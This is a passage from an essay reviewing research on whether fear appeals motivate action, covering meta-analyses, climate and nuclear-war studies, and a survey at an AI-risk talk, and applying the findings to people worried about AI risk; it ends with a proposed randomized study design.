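If fear paralyses people in general, its effect should be negative whatever their efficacy. If Witte is right, *b* is positive, and the effect is negative for people with low efficacy but positive for people with high efficacy. A third possibility is that fear nearly always helps, but helps more when people know what to do.

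An experimenter can test this by randomly dividing people into four groups, one for each cell of the table. In a 2010 study by Smerecnik and Ruiter, some people read that condoms prevent HIV infection and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. A stronger threat made the first group more willing to follow the advice and the second group slightly less willing, as Witte would predict. But each comparison involved only 30 people, so the difference could easily be chance. When Wurtele and Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise in 1987, the threat worked best on those who had read nothing about efficacy. Single studies this small can support almost any view, so researchers combine them.

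### Two reviews that seem to disagree

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest review. It combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants, and compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. It measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. This means the typical person who got the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

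Suppose 10 out of 100 people like Ruth would write to their representative without seeing a frightening message. Suppose also that willingness to write follows a bell curve, and that the message shifts everyone along it by *d*.

| Type of fear message | Effect (*d*) | People out of 100 who would act |
|---|---|---|
| No fear message | 0 | 10 |
| All fear messages | 0.29 | 16 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 20 |
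| Without one | 0.21 | 14 |
| Recommending a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 20 |
| Recommending repeated acts, such as exercise | 0.21 | 14 |

The last column is probably optimistic, because the effects include changes in attitudes and intentions, and people often don't do what they intend to.

Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for types of message, advice or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfire and found none, although some individual studies found negative effects. Even messages that didn't assure people they could act effectively had a positive effect on average. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that fear generally paralyses people.

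Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a less encouraging conclusion from far fewer studies. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and six qualified. When efficacy was high, more threat increased the recommended behaviour, with an effect size of 0.31. When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of more threat was negative, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Raising efficacy had a large effect, 0.71, but only on people who faced a high threat. Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the campaign also raises efficacy.

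The results differ partly because a message without an efficacy statement doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably already knows there is a vaccine. Such messages make up most of the larger review, whereas the smaller one used experiments that set efficacy high for some people and low for others. The larger review also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Its comparison of messages with and without efficacy statements was mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too.

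The smaller review is therefore a better test of Witte's model, but six studies are too few to settle much. In a 2018 published exchange, critics and defenders of fear appeals agreed that frightening people does little good if they don't think they can respond, but disagreed about whether it does harm.

### Whether doubt makes fear backfire

People who hear about the danger of AI often hear that nobody knows how to prevent it, so it matters a great deal whether casting doubt on efficacy does harm. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated messages that did not mention efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. They combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, measured only intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31. Albarracín also worked on the 2015 review, and the two analyses share many studies, so their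 similar averages are not independent confirmation.

| What people read besides the threat | Effect (*d*) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The response works | 0.35 | 81 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 | 60 |
| The response may not work | 0.23 | 17 |
| You can do it | 0.29 | 44 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 | 104 |
| It is hard to do | 0.09 | 10 |

Fear appeals did not backfire on average, even when people read that the advice might not work. The effect was weakest among people who read that the advice was hard to follow, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.23. This partly supports the idea that fear appeals do not work on people who feel unable to follow the advice, but the result comes from only 575 participants.

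Telling people that the response works roughly doubled the effect, but telling them that they could do it made no difference. This doesn't fit well with Witte's model, in which both beliefs matter. Perhaps being told "It'll be easy, don't worry" doesn't convince anyone. An earlier review that Bigsby and Albarracín summarise looked at programmes that had succeeded in changing what people believed. Those that strengthened both beliefs had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that strengthened only the belief that the response works. These figures come from seven and eight studies, but they suggest that Ruth would gain more from an afternoon with someone who already tests hospital plans than from encouragement.

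Results also varied by subject. The effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment, which would raise the number of letter writers from 10 to 11. A person who goes for cancer screening protects their own life. Someone who cuts their emissions gets almost none of the benefit and can't solve the problem alone, and the same is true of someone who works on AI risk. (Tannenbaum and colleagues got a larger figure, 0.24, for messages about the environment and society, so the gap is uncertain.)

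### More fear, and more anxious people

Very frightening messages do not seem to work better than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared the two. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is wide enough to allow for a modest benefit or a modest harm from the extra fear.

Frightening people is also much easier than getting them to act. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) reviewed 13 experiments on road safety. The messages frightened people a great deal but had no significant effect on how they drove in laboratory tests.

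Fear may often change people's intentions without changing what they do, but researchers seldom test for this. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people saw a tetanus flipchart either with or without a fear appeal, and both groups were equally likely to get the vaccine.

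People who are already anxious may react worse to frightening messages. Two older studies in the 2015 review divided participants by anxiety. In Janis and Feshbach's 1954 study, a more frightening message had an effect of −0.68 on anxious people and −0.14 on the others. In Wheatley and Oshikawa's 1970 study, the effect was −0.14 on anxious people and 0.30 on the others. Each group had only 47 to 80 people, so these results are only a hint. But critics such as Valentine are mainly concerned about people who were already frightened, and an average over the general public could hide harm to them.

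### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than tetanus is, because people can't protect only themselves from it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy account of climate change as a serious threat to humanity. The researchers then measured people's beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information about it. They also gave people a tedious on-screen task that paid for real trees, and counted how many each person earned.

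Of the 11 messages about climate change, the gloomy one increased sharing the most, by about 12 percent. No message strengthened belief by more than about 2 percent, and the one that strengthened it most made climate change feel closer to home. None increased tree-planting, and several reduced it. Norwegian SciTech News (2024) reports that the gloomy message lowered support for reforestation in some countries, and that it hardened the views of people who were already sceptical about climate change.

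In an essay for Resilience, some of the researchers compared the result to posting catastrophic memes for "a few dopamine hits" while the world burns. The result fits what critics of fear expect, since the gloomy message increased the easiest act but didn't increase tree-planting, which took effort. But gloom may not have caused the drop in tree-planting, since other messages reduced it too. People who had just worked through any message may have had less patience for a dull task. The experiment also didn't vary efficacy separately, so it can't show whether the gloomy message would have done better with a convincing plan attached.

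Sharing still has some value, since a gloomy article that reached a million readers might produce more letters to representatives than a hopeful one that nobody shared. But if Ruth wants volunteers who will spend their evenings on a campaign, the climate results give her no reason to choose the gloomy article.

### Who campaigned against nuclear war

During the Cold War, millions of people believed that nuclear war might kill them and did nothing about it. In 1983 Tyler and McGraw found that people in a Chicago sample put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a half. A Pittsburgh survey from the same year gave an average of about a third. Both figures are well above Ruth's estimate for AI.

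In *People's reactions to nuclear war*, Susan Fiske (1987) reviewed research on why so few people acted. Activists thought about the issue more often than the average citizen and had a stronger sense of political efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can influence what governments do. Fiske did not find everyone else's inaction surprising, because most people do little about most political issues, including ones they consider important. Critics who infer from inaction that believers in AI risk are insincere or paralysed by fear overlook this simpler explanation.

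These findings fit Witte's model, but surveys can't establish what caused what. A sense of efficacy might lead people to join a campaign, or they might acquire it after joining, when they meet other members and win something. Better evidence comes from an experiment in a University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*. Frightening people about nuclear war increased activism among women and reduced it among men. A statistical analysis of the same data found direct links between people's intentions to act and both denial and their sense of power over political events.

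Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar pattern, so the difference between men and women is less likely to be a fluke. The effect of a fear appeal rose by about 0.03 for every additional 10 percentage points of women in the audience. Extrapolated from an all-male audience to an all-female one, the difference is about 0.31, slightly more than the average effect of fear appeals. But the studies being compared may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that sex is the reason.

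Research on American teenagers also suggests that worry and hopelessness are different things. Powell's University of Chicago thesis describes a 1986 analysis by Diamond and Bachman of surveys of high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that what people had called nuclear anxiety had two parts with different patterns of answers. "Nuclear concern" meant worrying often about the risk of war, and "nuclear despair" meant expecting annihilation. A student could have one without much of the other, so a single score for fear would have hidden the difference.

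### An evening at Harvard

We have so far learned more about belief than about action from research on messages about AI itself. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the MIRI president who wrote about the grim-o-meter. He spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

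The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Participants chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range, from the one centred on 50 to the next one up. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most; of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

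This audience had chosen to hear a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its starting median of 50 percent was ten times the figure AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates simply because they had spent an hour on the subject or wanted to agree with the speaker. It also asked people to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so in Witte's terms they were judging the threat as if nobody would respond to it.

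Nobody asked the audience whether anything could prevent the disaster. Two people could have left the hall with the same 70 percent estimate of the risk, one convinced that a treaty would prevent the disaster and the other that nothing would. Under Witte's model, they would behave very differently the next day. Kestin and Soares did not measure whether people were frightened or whether they later gave money, signed a petition or changed jobs. Their results show that an hour of argument can raise people's estimates of the risk, but critics of fear are worried about the step after that.

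### What carries over to AI

Anyone who wants people to act on AI risk should probably tell them about a specific response and why it might work. This advice follows from the most consistent result in this research, but it is easier to apply to tetanus, where doctors know that the vaccine works, than to AI, where nobody knows how much a law on auditors would lower the risk of catastrophe. A campaigner who claimed to know might recruit more volunteers, but would be misleading them. It would be more honest to recommend a smaller step whose results people can check, such as testing one hospital's plan for an AI failure.

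Threat and efficacy are also harder to separate for AI. A smoker may have a high risk of cancer but a good chance of avoiding it by quitting. But when Felix puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 percent, he has already allowed for everything people might do to prevent it, so his estimate implies low response efficacy as well as high threat. The model therefore predicts that he is more likely than Ruth to avoid the subject. That prediction could stop applying to him if he asked how much a particular project would improve the odds.

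The research applies better to some of Ruth's options than to others. Writing a letter or making a donation is a single act, like getting a vaccination. A career in safety work takes years of skilled effort, and fear appeals were only about half as effective for repeated acts as for single ones. Even the repeated acts studied, such as exercising or flossing, are simple compared with designing a test for an AI model. If fear appeals become still less effective as the work gets more demanding, a frightening message would do little to keep her in such a career, but no experiment has tested anything nearly that demanding.

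The participants also differed from people who work on AI safety. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, about half of the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, and most participants had shown no particular interest in the danger before a researcher described it. Safety workers chose their subject, and some have lived with anxiety or burnout for years. A few minutes of fear in a laboratory might motivate someone even if years of fear would exhaust them.

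A more basic limitation is that these studies counted a message as successful if people did what it recommended. Even foolish advice would have counted as a success if frightened people had followed it. The studies can therefore show that fear often gets people to act, but they don't address Valentine's other complaint, that frightened people choose the wrong things to do.

### A study that would settle more

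A better study would start with people like Ruth, who worry about AI and want to help but have done little so far. Frightening them further would be hard to justify, so the researchers could try to reduce their fear. They would offer a randomly chosen half of the volunteers treatment for anxiety immediately, and the other half the same treatment a year later. Half of each group would also get a mentor and a well-defined project, and the rest a reading list. After a month, the researchers would check whether the treatment had reduced fear and whether the mentor had raised efficacy.

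The main views of fear predict different results during the first year:

| View | Effect of treatment on people with a reading list | Effect of treatment on people with a mentor and project |
|---|---|---|
| Fear generally paralyses | They do more | They do more |
| Witte's model | Less avoidance, perhaps a little more work | No gain, perhaps less work |
| Fear drives people to act | They do less | They do less |
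| Fear makes little difference | No change | No change |

The study would also test Valentine's advice to deal with the fear first against Ngo's view that people can do good work in the meantime. If untreated volunteers with a mentor did as much good work as treated ones, Ngo would be right about people like them.

The number of volunteers needed depends on how much the effect of treatment differs between people with a mentor and people without one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size *D*, the researchers would need roughly

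people in each of the four groups = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D²

If *D* were 0.22, the difference Tannenbaum and colleagues found between messages with and without an efficacy statement, the study would need about 650 people in each of its four groups. The total of 2,600 is more than twice the number of full-time safety staff in the 2025 count, so the researchers would have to recruit from introductory courses and campaign groups. But a year of mentoring ought to have a larger effect than a sentence in a leaflet, and if *D* were 0.5, the study would need about 500 people in total.

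The researchers would record letters, donations, job applications and hours worked, and keep in touch with people who gave up. Judges who knew the field, but not which group each person was in, would rate how useful the work was, because a frightened volunteer might work longer than a calm one but on a worse plan.
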